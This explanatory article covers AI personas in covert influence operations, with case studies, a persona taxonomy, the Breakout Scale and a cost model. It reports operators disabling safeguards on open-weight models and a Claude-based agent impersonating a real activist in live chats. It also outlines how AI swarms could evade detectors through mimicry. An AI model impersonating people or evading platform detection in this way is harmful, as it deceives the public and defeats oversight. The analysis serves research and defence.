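# Persistent AI personas in coordinated influence operations

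## What sockpuppets, AI personas and influence operations are

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Its operators may work for a government, a political party, a movement in exile or an advertising agency with a paying client. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a simple case in which someone creates a hundred social media accounts that look like ordinary citizens of one country and uses them all to push the same political view over a week. A reader who sees a dozen of these accounts may conclude that many independent people agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls that false impression synthetic consensus. Other operations use a front, an invented organisation such as a think tank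 or news site that hides the real sponsor.

Some writers use the term "influence operation" more broadly. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* accepts that some influence operations can be acceptable, and grades them by the transparency of their origins, the quality of their content and what they call on people to do. The narrower definition used here excludes a health ministry's signed vaccination adverts, because anyone can see who paid for them.

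Social media companies use the term coordinated inauthentic behavior for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them. Anthropic traced one such network, about 70 invented local news sites with matching accounts on X, to a French advertising agency after the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Under Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, false identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The definition does not depend on content or ideology, so a network that posts only true statements can still break the rule. Earlier versions of the policy also required that operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has since dropped that condition, so counts of networks from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.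 A takedown is the removal of a network's accounts. Attribution, a reasoned finding about who operates, pays for or directs the network, is a separate and often harder task.

A sockpuppet is a fake account through which a person speaks under a false identity, such as a restaurant owner who reviews the restaurant while posing as a customer. Researchers who study online forums tend to define it by who controls the account instead. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar and colleagues (2017) counted any account as a sockpuppet if its owner ran at least one other account, and called the owner the puppetmaster. Across nine discussion communities, they found that two sockpuppets with the same puppetmaster were more likely than random pairs of ordinary users to post at the same time and in the same discussion. Most pairs were neutral towards each other, but in 30% of cases one account supported the other, and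 in 10% one attacked the other. *Social Media Identity Deception Detection* (2021) records another use of the term, for a new account that a banned user opens to get back in. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) excludes that case by requiring that the accounts operate at the same time, and adds that human-like generated text is making the distinction between sockpuppets and automated accounts less clear.

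A persona is the invented identity behind one or more accounts. It consists of a name, history, opinions, voice and contacts. For example, an operator might invent a retired nurse who distrusts her local council, then give her a Facebook profile, an X account and a circle of friends. The nurse is the persona, and the operator can keep using her after losing either account.

A language model is an AI system trained on text that can write, converse and follow instructions. An operator in Kenya used one, Claude, to produce political tweets in batches of exactly 50. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks such as opening accounts or posting. The New York Times story *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram,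 Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics.

Those agents ran on Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot see how people use it or stop them. In most of the cases in the Times story, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would block this kind of work. Anthropic could find and ban the Kenyan operator because the requests went through Anthropic's own service, but no company handles the requests when an operator runs the model on their own computer. IISD, a policy institute, says in its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. AI developers' misuse reports therefore miss most of what operators do with models they run themselves.

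### Producing content, getting it seen, winning trust

An influence operation has to produce content, get it in front of people, and win their belief or trust. AI may help much more with some of these tasks than with others, and much confusion about "AI-powered propaganda" comes from treating evidence about whether AI helps produce content as evidence about whether it helps win belief or trust.

The gains in production are clear from the French agency's network, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Yet most of the content Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement from real audiences. Among the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, the widest authentic reach came from state media distribution over FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television, which already had audiences. Anthropic's cases probably understate what the operators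 would have achieved if left alone, because Anthropic catches operations while they are still producing material and disrupted several before they could build an audience.

Reach is also easy to fake, so a large view count may reflect very few real viewers. One commercial platform aimed at Malaysia let users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one user requested a million views on the prime minister's account.

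*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The introduction to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, describes Russian operations that rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. The Clemson team tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Someone who searches for a rumour and rejects it has still spent time on it, so "effect" has to include attention and behaviour as well as opinion.

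Trust, by contrast, attaches to a person rather than a claim. Someone who trusts the retired nurse may pass on her posts, tell her things in private or do her a favour months later. If personas that build relationships have an advantage, it is most likely in gaining trust, though they may also reach more people when real contacts repost what they write.

### Five levels of persona

Fake accounts differ in how much of an identity they have and how automated they are. Five levels cover most of the variation.

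| Level | Who does what | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disposable account | An operator or simple script creates it in bulk and abandons it freely | It has little history outside the campaign and no sustained exchanges with outsiders |
| 2. Deep persona run by a person | A person writes the posts, makes the decisions and keeps up the contacts | The identity stays consistent for months, outsiders deal with it as an individual, and staff records or testimony show a human author |
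| 3. Model-written account | A model writes the posts; a person or fixed script decides what to do with them | Prompts or saved outputs match the published posts |
| 4. Model-directed account | A model chooses the actions: whom to follow, when to post, whether to reply | Logs or code show the model selecting among actions without a person approving each one |
| 5. Account that converses and remembers | A model talks with other people and uses what it learned about them in later conversations | Messages draw on exchanges from earlier days, and logs or memory files show that the model retrieved them |

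A persistent AI persona is a level 5 account that keeps its identity and its memory of other people over weeks or months. Schroeder and colleagues warn of AI swarms, in which many agents with persistent identities and memory would coordinate with one another.

An account at a higher level is not necessarily more effective. A patient employee running one deep persona at level 2 could do more damage than a thousand model-directed accounts that nobody reads. A model-written account doesn't need a deep persona either. The Kenyan operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into posts for accounts that needed no life story. An account should be placed at the highest level whose test the evidence meets, whatever the operator claims in its sales material.

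Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart, because automation can look like the model is deciding what to do. One operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 fabricated stories and 15 image prompts, while a second script queued YouTube videos long in advance. The daily running took hardly any human attention, but the case belongs at level 3 because the model made no decisions about what the accounts did. "Warm-up" routines, which make a new account behave like an ordinary user for a while before the operator puts it to work, don't establish level 4 either, since a fixed set of rules can do that too. The agents in the Times story do seem to reach level 4, based on statements from security researchers and unnamed US officials, though the story describes the campaigns as crude.

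Level 5 requires memory of a particular kind. In an operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian exile opposition group, the operators told a Claude-based agent that it was now a certain real activist, had it read roughly 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, and used it for live political conversations with his contacts. The agent platform kept long-term memory files. The contents that Anthropic lists, however, are things like banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The operators also compiled dossiers on dozens of people from archived messages, but Anthropic does not say whether the agent consulted them as it talked. The case clearly passes the conversing half of the test, and the remembering half remains uncertain. (The identity was also stolen rather than invented, so the agent inherited trust that a new persona would have had to earn.)

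Most of these tests need evidence from inside the operation. An outsider can often spot a disposable account from its profile, but a well-written post looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Social media platforms usually see an operation only once its content is circulating. An AI developer sees the prompts earlier but, as Anthropic admits, loses sight of the operation once it goes live. Few cases include evidence from both the platform and the developer.

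### The Breakout Scale

Many investigators use the Breakout Scale to compare how far operations have spread. Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the research firm Graphika, proposed it in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and explained it further in an essay for a collection by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022), *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*. Investigators count the communities exposed to the content and the platforms that carry it. A community is a like-minded group that gets content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include social media, traditional media and the statements of celebrities.

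- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform. Bots that retweet only each other belong here. So does a partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers, if they already agree with it and the posts travel no further.
- Category Two: the content appears on several platforms without leaving its community, or reaches several communities on a single platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, and real users mostly ignored them.
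- Category Three: the content is on several platforms and several communities share it on each. Nimmo regards this as a possible tipping point, since reporters who cover social media may soon pick it up.
- Category Four: mainstream media report the content uncritically. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in an article about a backlash against Starbucks.
- Category Five: a celebrity, candidate or other high-profile person amplifies it. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, did so by unveiling leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.
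- Category Six: the operation triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. Nimmo's later essay words this as causing, or posing a credible risk of, a direct effect in the real world, and excludes generic threats from operators who show no ability to carry them out.

A long-running operation can move between categories, so Nimmo recommends rating it at a series of moments. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage mostly stayed at Category Two, but jumped to Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers. A single overall rating for a long-lived persona would hide this kind of jump.

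Ratings also depend on who does the rating. Anthropic put one operation, which it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, in Category Three, giving as its reason that the activity ran across several social media platforms. Under Nimmo's definition, that qualifies only for Category Two unless several communities also shared the content. A one-category difference between two investigators' reports should not carry much weight.

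The larger limitation is that the scale measures spread, not whether anyone changed their mind. Anthropic presents it as a way to evaluate an operation's impact, but Nimmo claims only that it compares *potential* impact, using evidence that investigators can observe while an operation is under way. Nimmo treats going unseen as a sign of failure, though being seen is not enough for success. That principle is reasonable for an operation meant to go viral, but it works badly for a persona meant to gain the confidence of five well-placed people entirely through private messages.

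*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* presses this objection and proposes a framework that would also count individual conversations between people and AI and an account's integration into a community. It builds on Anthropic's remark in April 2025 that the field needed ways to evaluate relationship building as well as viral impact. For example, Anthropic rated the operation that impersonated the Iranian activist Category Two because the network distributed content through its own media properties and amplifier accounts. That rating is correct under the scale's rules, but it doesn't measure what the activist's contacts disclosed or did after talking to an AI they believed was him.

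### The question in testable form

Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* that informed policy is extremely hard to develop without a way to measure the technology's material impacts. For personas, this means measuring whether one that builds relationships earns more trust, lasts longer, reaches more people or has more effect than a sockpuppet, and at what cost.

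Each term needs a measure that an investigator could count. Trust can be measured by what contacts do, such as confiding in the persona or acting on its requests. Lifetime is the time from an account's first activity to its takedown or abandonment. The Breakout Scale gives a rough measure of reach if the investigator excludes the operation's own accounts. Effect is a change in what people believe, discuss or do, compared with similar people who never encountered the persona. Cost includes staff hours, computing and replacement accounts, ideally calculated per relationship maintained.

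If an AI persona with memory outperforms a disposable account, it may do so only because deep personas outperform shallow ones, whoever runs them. To isolate what software adds, a study has to compare the AI persona with a deep persona run by a person, with the same targets and the same amount of time. The AI persona could still have an advantage without being more persuasive if it earned the same trust for a small fraction of the wages.

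## What theory predicts when software runs the persona

If software lowers the cost of earning trust, an operator can maintain far more relationships. Schroeder and colleagues argue in a January 2026 *Science* paper that many AI personas working together could also fake public agreement, faster and more cheaply than human staff can.

They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African information ecosystems, uses a looser definition that requires only partially persistent identities or roles and some autonomy. It puts networks of distinct characters that people still largely direct in a separate category,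 coordinated synthetic personas. A hundred accounts with different life stories and model-written posts would belong in that category if an employee chose all their actions.

### How a swarm would fake agreement

Synthetic consensus depends on people adjusting their opinions to what their peers seem to think. Suppose one operator runs the loudest accounts opposing a local tax in a parents' group, a gardening forum and a football page. Someone who reads all three will probably treat them as three separate pieces of evidence, though there is only one. Schroeder and colleagues compare this to the "wisdom of crowds", where many people's combined judgement can beat an expert's, but only if they judge independently.

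They list five capabilities that would make such a deception easier. They mostly treat the five as working together, so the reader partly has to infer how each one leads to synthetic consensus.

Software could let one adversary coordinate thousands of personas, each adapting to its surroundings and periodically checking in with a central system. The same claim could then appear in many communities in different words, making the speakers look independent. The software could also map social networks, identify receptive communities and win followers there with tailored appeals. This matters because people treat a view as a peer's only if it comes from someone who seems to belong to their community.

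Mimicry would keep the false majority online long enough for people to notice it. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and realistic photos, local slang and irregular posting times remove much of that similarity. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and build the apparent consensus around whichever wording attracts the most agreement. Finally, agents can stay in a community around the clock for as long as the operator pays for them. Schroeder and colleagues expect this persistence to shift a community's language and identity gradually. For a persona that builds relationships, persistence is the most important of these capabilities, because a history and a circle of contacts take time to acquire.

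Schroeder and colleagues cite studies showing that generative tools can expand propaganda output without making it less credible, and that conversations with language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. As a baseline, they cite a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, run by people, that had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. None of these studies shows a swarm entering a real community and changing what its members think the majority believes. That step is a forecast, and they call their routes to harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from content.

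The forecast has also become more cautious. In a May 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues called swarms an imminent development and wrote that they might create the illusion of majority agreement "within days". The published version omits both phrases and adds trends that might limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified outlets. In the preprint, they also expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term, with agents adapting only to a limited extent.

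Two of the capabilities, rapid message testing and mimicry, seem weaker for slow relationship-building than for ordinary posting. Testing messages at machine speed needs fast feedback. A post can collect likes within an hour, but a friendship built over six months gives the operator only one result at the end. An operator could run many friendships in parallel, but could not learn from them at anything like the speed the paper describes. Mimicry is limited because accounts that vary their wording and schedules must still converge on the same claim to simulate consensus, and the defences that Schroeder and colleagues propose include looking for that convergence.

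Several of the same researchers have since simulated such campaigns. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 model-driven operators among 10,000 simulated civilians and compared the results with matched runs without operators, repeating the comparison 13 times. Relative to the matched runs, all three target attitudes moved in the intended direction. On a 0-to-10 scale, the campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

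These numbers are weak evidence about real people. The simulation changes a civilian's attitude by a formula that multiplies, among other things, a language model's rating of the post's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in the source and a preset rate of change. Relevant posts move attitudes because the researchers built the simulation that way. The simulation also had one operator for every ten civilians, a far higher ratio than most real campaigns could achieve. Olejnik and colleagues state that they do not estimate real-world persuasion. Their work is more useful for recording separately whether a post exists, whether anyone could see it, whether someone did see it and whether that person's attitude changed.

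### The 2023 forecast and what has happened since

Much of this argument predates the term "swarm". Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, drew on a workshop of 30 experts held in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. They predicted that language models would attract more propagandists, favour firms that sell influence for hire, and make campaigns cheaper to scale. They thought the models would also improve messages written for unfamiliar cultures and make networks harder to spot, because propagandists would no longer rely on copied text. They expected new tactics too, and their main example was a model that holds extended one-on-one conversations with targets, perhaps as an interactive social media persona. They wrote that existing models had little capacity for long dialogue, and they called the exercise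 inherently speculative.

The predictions about production came true fairly quickly. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia* describes OpenAI's May 2024 announcement that it had banned accounts linked to five covert operations. The operators had used its models to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and debug code. One operation was traced to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, which fits the prediction about influence for hire. OpenAI found that none of the operations had gained significant traction with real people.

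The evidence so far gives less support to the prediction about discoverability. Models can produce many variations of a text, but operators don't always use this ability, as the French agency's near-identical articles showed. This evidence is biased, though, because careless operators are the easiest to catch.

One-on-one conversation took longer to appear. It is not among the 2024 uses that Michigan Public lists, but by 2026 Anthropic had found an agent that impersonated an Iranian activist in live political conversations. High impact took the longest. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, October 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, the first it has considered high impact. Both used invented professionals to get material into established media, so they are better evidence for personas that deceive editors than for swarms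 that simulate a crowd.

### What a patient persona costs

Early cost estimates dealt with posts rather than relationships. Goldstein and colleagues proposed that a model that costs almost nothing to run saves money if a person can review drafts until they find a usable one in less time, on average, than it takes to write a post. If one draft in five is usable, the person has to be able to review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

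Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the cost of producing posts from reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms. A post written by a person had an expected cost of $0.44, and one generated without human review cost about $0.01. When a person checked every draft, savings were at most about 70%, because the reviewer's wages made up most of the cost. Musser warned that for some operations, content may cost less than maintaining fake accounts or finding ways to distribute the material.

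Neither estimate covers the time a persona spends building relationships before it becomes useful to the operation. The model below is an original illustration of that time and uses invented figures.

Suppose a persona costs *s* to create and *m* a month to run. The platform removes personas at a constant rate *h* a month, so the chance that one is still active after *t* months is e^(−h·t), and the average lifetime is 1/h months. The persona produces nothing for the first *w* months while it builds trust, then produces value *v* every month until the platform removes it.

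- The expected cost over the persona's lifetime is s + m/h.
- The chance of surviving the first *w* months is e^(−h·w). Because the removal rate is constant, a persona that gets this far can expect another 1/h months, so its expected value is v·e^(−h·w)/h.
- The operator breaks even when the two are equal: v·e^(−h·w)/h = s + m/h.
- Multiplying both sides by h·e^(h·w) gives **v = (m + s·h)·e^(h·w)**.

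The bracketed term is the monthly cost of keeping one persona running, including replacements. The exponential accounts for the cost of waiting, since the operator also pays for personas that the platform removes before they become useful.

Suppose a persona costs $50 to create and $200 a month to run, needs six months to build trust, and faces a removal rate of 0.05 a month. At the $2.86 to $9.53 an hour that Musser derives from Russian job adverts of 2014 and 2015, $200 would buy roughly 21 to 70 hours of work. Now suppose software cuts the running cost to $20. This 90% cut falls between Musser's 70% with human review and the roughly 98% implied by the per-post figures without review.

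| Persona | Monthly cost (m) | Removal rate (h) | Chance of lasting six months | Break-even value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by a person | $200 | 0.05 | 74% | $273 |
| Run by software | $20 | 0.05 | 74% | $30 |
| Run by software, removed more often | $20 | 0.3345 | 13% | $273 |
| Run by a person, removed equally often | $200 | 0.3345 | 13% | $1,613 |

Software lowers the break-even value from about $273 to about $30, so it becomes worthwhile to pursue relationships that didn't justify an employee's time. The removal rate would have to rise to about 0.33, nearly seven times its starting value, to cancel the saving. The average persona would then last three months, half the time it needs to become useful.

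A sevenfold rise in the removal rate is much less than a platform would need against disposable accounts. With no waiting period (w = 0) and the other figures unchanged, the removal rate would have to reach 3.65 a month to cancel the same saving, which means an average account life of about eight days. Software can therefore build relationships slowly at low cost, but this strategy is sensitive to detection. A defender needs to catch most of these personas before the friendships become useful to the operation, but doesn't have to catch them within days.

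The last row of the table shows, however, that if the platform gets better at catching every kind of persona, software remains far cheaper than staff and the operator still has an incentive to automate. Detection removes software's advantage only if software personas get caught more often than those run by people. That might happen if software personas share servers or habits of phrasing, but it might not if employees make more mistakes.

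The model also assumes that every surviving persona wins trust. If only a fraction *q* do, the break-even value must be divided by *q*. With equal removal rates, the software persona in this example could win trust one-ninth as often as the employee's and still break even at the same value. Software's poor conversation therefore protects people less than it might seem to, provided that failures cost little and do not alert anyone.

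A constant removal rate is probably the least realistic assumption. Platforms may catch many accounts in their first days and then leave the survivors alone, which would favour patient operators. They also remove whole networks at once, so an operator could lose a thousand linked personas together even if the average lifetime was long.

### Is distribution the real bottleneck?

All of this would matter much less if the cost of running personas was never the main obstacle. In an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, accepted that AI had helped the five operations of 2024 produce more and translate better, but said that they still struggled to put the material in front of people "in a way that seems credible". Goldstein and DiResta likewise stressed that effort isn't engagement, since fake accounts can exist without anyone paying attention to them. *Is AI-generated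 disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues more strongly that generative AI reduces bad actors' costs without giving them new capabilities, and that distribution has always been the bottleneck.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, give the fullest explanation of why cheaper production might change little. False stories are already plentiful and cheap to produce, and most go unnoticed. People who consume a lot of them tend to seek them out because of partisanship or distrust of institutions, and the existing supply already meets their demand. Generative AI also does not increase the limited attention people have. Simon et al. acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

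Recent evidence supports part of this view. In Jackson and Hendrix, the Clemson researchers describe following 11 of the fabricated stories about President Zelenskyy, all concerning supposed luxury purchases. They picked words that had rarely been used alongside his name, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", and measured how much of the talk about him on X included them. In the week after a story appeared, it made up about 8% of that talk on average. The Russian campaign reached this share largely by using influencers who already had audiences. It did not need to befriend anyone, so a persona that spends six months making friends has to compete with the simpler option of using an influencer.

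The reply is that a conversation is a form of distribution. A private message does not have to compete for a place in a ranked feed, and a trusted member of a group chat can reach everyone in it with a single post. On this view, a persona that talks to people delivers content as it makes it, whereas a fake news site has to do the two separately. Nimmo's wording about seeming credible to an audience is compatible with this view, because a relationship is supposed to create that credibility.

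The sceptics' earlier work mostly did not address this case. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that pose as real people, form relationships at scale and then feed their contacts misinformation, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". That was reasonable in 2023, but it means their conclusion doesn't cover persistent AI personas.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that close bonds with chatbots remain unusual, that users stay aware that the chatbot is artificial, and that even long-term romantic partners rarely argue each other into new political views. A covert persona's contacts believe they are talking to a person, so the point about awareness does not apply to them. The point about partners is a serious objection to the idea that a friendly stranger could change votes, but a weaker one when the operator wants a contact to repost an article,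 admit the persona to a private group or pass on a document.

Simon and Altay also argue that generative AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy, however much it improves the content. This is probably the central disagreement, because a persona that spends months being helpful in a group is an attempt to create a source that people trust. Whether software can do that reliably is an empirical question.

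Even if it can, conversation reaches relatively few people. A thousand personas with 50 contacts each would reach at most 50,000 people directly. That is very few in a national election but a great many in a mayoral race or an exile community. The case that distribution is the bottleneck therefore looks strong for mass persuasion but much weaker for operations aimed at small groups.

AI systems may also give operators a way to reach people without going through influencers or friends. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate in October 2026. Schroeder and colleagues had warned that operators might plant material for future models to learn from. But the Texas video was less than two weeks old when the article appeared,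 so the tools more likely found the claims on the live web than in their training data.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The two sides make different predictions about where an operation's audience comes from. If distribution limits reach, cheaper personas should produce more accounts and posts, but the number of real people reached should still depend on influencers, state media and advertising. If conversation is itself a form of distribution, personas that talk to people should gain an audience without any of these, and that audience should grow as the personas age.

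The most direct test would compare personas from the same operation, of similar age and with similar posting habits, some of which converse with outsiders while others only post. Investigators would count how often real people reposted each persona, invited it to private groups or did what it asked. Platforms could also trace what share of a post's readers reached it through someone the persona had previously messaged. A high share would support the reply to the sceptics. If the personas that converse did no better than those that only post, automated conversation would add to an operation's output without adding to its influence.

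The cost model needs removal rates by account age, reported separately for personas run by software and by staff. It also needs an estimate of how much a relationship is worth to the operator, which takedown data cannot show but internal budgets or staff testimony might. Finding few successful AI personas among exposed operations would not show that few exist, because personas that never raise suspicion aren't counted.

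## Personas run by people: campaigns and measured effects

Human operators used personas to build relationships years before language models could hold a conversation. These deep personas run by people (level 2) are the baseline for judging persistent AI personas. Four campaigns between 2014 and 2020 show what the operators obtained and how they were exposed. Investigators learned far more about the accounts than about the offices behind them, so staff numbers are mostly missing, and the best clues to how much effort the campaigns took are posting patterns and payments.

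### From thousands of accounts to thirteen

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran the largest campaign, in which its staff posed as Americans on social media. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, a report for the US Senate, covers its operations against Americans from 2014 through 2017. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) obtained Twitter's full list of 4,256 IRA accounts for *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*.

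Few of those accounts mattered much. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in their survey respondents' feeds. Howard, Ganesh and colleagues concluded in *The IRA, Social Media and Political Polarization in the United States, 2012-2018* that some accounts gained "meaningful influence in online communities" after months of blending in with real users. Bail and colleagues object that such conclusions rest largely on reading the posts and counting engagement with them, neither of which shows that anyone changed their mind.

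The IRA's clearest result was getting real people to act. CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped* (2020), an article about a later campaign, reports that the IRA had posed as Black Lives Matter activists and gun-rights groups and recruited unwitting Americans to organise protests and stage stunts.

The accounts were also hard to remove. Twitter suspended many of them in early 2017, which cut the number regularly active each day from about 300 to 100. But three-quarters of the IRA accounts that Bail's respondents interacted with dated from before that crackdown, and these had large followings. This fits the suspicion that platforms catch many personas early and leave the survivors alone, although people are also more likely to encounter popular accounts. On Instagram, according to the *IRA Report Appendices* (2022), monthly posting peaked in 2017, after the election,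 and fell sharply that summer, probably because Instagram found the accounts. Twitter and the Senate Intelligence Committee identified the accounts on Bail's list in early 2018.

By 2020, people linked to the IRA were running far fewer personas. Their website, Peace Data, posed as an independent left-wing news outlet and had invented editors with computer-generated faces. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues counted 13 accounts and two pages on Facebook, and roughly as many on Twitter and LinkedIn. The site's earliest articles date from December 2019, and Facebook announced on 1 September 2020 that it had removed the network, so the operation lasted less than nine months.

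The editors built relationships mainly with writers. They approached freelancers, usually by private message, and offered them paid work. In Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign*, six of these writers described prompt payment and fees of $100 to $250 an article. An advert on a freelancing site offered $75. Musser estimates that a troll-farm post costs $0.44. Even a $75 article cost as much as about 170 such posts, so the operators evidently valued real authors highly. The personas also chose people with something to gain. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) described writers who needed income during the pandemic or were struggling to break into journalism.

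In July 2020, after Jack Delaney had lost his restaurant job, an editor called "Alex Lacusta" messaged him on Twitter and offered him a regular column. Delaney wrote three articles for $100 each. Lacusta then pitched all three to CounterPunch, an established left-wing American magazine, apparently to get Russian-commissioned work by a real American published there. CounterPunch didn't run them. It had already published articles by "Alice Donovan", a persona that US investigators later traced to Russian military intelligence. Delaney's article on the QAnon conspiracy theory did appear on another site, Citizen Truth, whose two Facebook posts about it drew two reactions and one comment.

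Peace Data's audience was small. Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) lists about 14,000 followers, only a little over 200 of them on the English page. The Arabic page's follower count looks inflated. One of its posts got eight likes on 19 May, and a nearly identical post got more than 9,600 the next day.

Facebook learned of the network from an FBI tip about activity elsewhere on the internet, not from any of this. The writers Reuters contacted said they had known nothing of any Russian backing until the takedown. Some had disliked the political slant their editors asked for, but assumed they were working for a left-wing website. The personas convinced the people they spoke to but had little success with anyone else.

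### Personas aimed at a few people

The people behind "Mia Ash", supposedly a young photographer in London, wanted access to computer networks and did not need an audience. This was espionage, which falls outside the definition of an influence operation, but it is one of the best-documented examples of a persona befriending its targets. *The Curious Case of Mia Ash*, by the computer security firm SecureWorks, dates the persona to April 2016 or earlier.

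On 13 January 2017, Mia Ash contacted an employee of a Middle Eastern organisation on LinkedIn, saying she was trying to reach people around the world. They exchanged messages about work, photography and travel. Within about a week she asked to move the conversation to Facebook, and they kept in touch there, by email and on WhatsApp. On 12 February she sent a "photography survey" and encouraged the employee to open it at work, from a corporate email account, so that it would function properly. The file contained code that, once enabled, would install software giving the attackers full control of the computer.

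The request came 30 days after the first message, but by then the persona's history went back at least nine months. Some of her LinkedIn connections were photographers, who probably made her look authentic. The others were mostly mid-level technical staff in industries such as oil, aerospace and healthcare, whose jobs suggested privileged access to company systems. Another contact had known her since before June 2016, and SecureWorks thought the two were probably still in touch when it published its findings about a year later. The firm could not tell whether this person was a victim, an admirer or an accomplice.

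Her exposure began with a cruder attack, in which fraudulent emails were sent to the same organisation around New Year, apparently without success. The malicious software in those emails matched the software in the survey. SecureWorks attributed both to a group it associates with the Iranian government, but calls this an assessment rather than a fact. It also infers from the group's continued use of fake profiles that they work. That inference is weak, since attackers may keep using a method that takes little effort even if it rarely succeeds. The Independent's *Iranian hackers used female 'honey pot' on social media to lure targets* notes that the researchers could not see how many targets the attackers had compromised.

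The fourth campaign targeted editors, using invented commentators to place opinion pieces. The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* identified at least 19 of these personas, who placed more than 90 pieces in 46 publications over about a year, starting in July 2019. The articles praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a tougher line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. One persona, "Raphael Badani", was presented as a consultant, had a column at the conservative outlet Newsmax and used photographs stolen from a San Diego businessman.

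That output comes to fewer than two articles a week, which one or two competent writers could have managed. None of the network's Twitter accounts had more than a few dozen followers, but its work appeared in the Washington Examiner, The Jerusalem Post and the South China Morning Post, and a French senator publicly praised one of the articles. On the Breakout Scale, publication in mainstream outlets would put the network at Category Four, and the senator's praise arguably at Category Five. Peace Data had a larger following but never got close to that. The Badani network's relationships gave it access to other people's audiences, and an editor may need only a plausible biography and a few polite emails to accept an article.

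Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, first noticed suspicious posts, and The Daily Beast then found technical links between two websites that published many of the commentators. The sites shared a registration date, an internet address and an account with Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors. Nobody has established from this evidence who paid for the network. International Policy Digest had already removed an article by one of the personas in September 2019 after criticism of its sourcing, but by November it was publishing another persona from the same network.

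Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading* (2019) describes Endless Mayfly, a network whose personas interacted with journalists, dissidents and activists both publicly and privately. Its fabricated stories led to incorrect media reports. The researchers thought the network was probably still active despite extensive exposure.

These cases suggest that a persona with a believable past can obtain a specific favour within weeks, sooner than the six months assumed in the cost model. How often the approach works is much less clear, because we know about the freelancers who accepted and the editors who published, but not how many people ignored the message. An AI persona with a 2% success rate might therefore be much worse than these operators, or about the same.

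### Software for running many personas

Ntrepid, a company that had won a US military contract for persona software by 2011, later wrote a commentary on the Badani case. *Investigation Demonstrates Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* observes that even minor technical or behavioural mistakes can undo such an operation. The software for the military was meant to help each operator manage several identities without making such mistakes.

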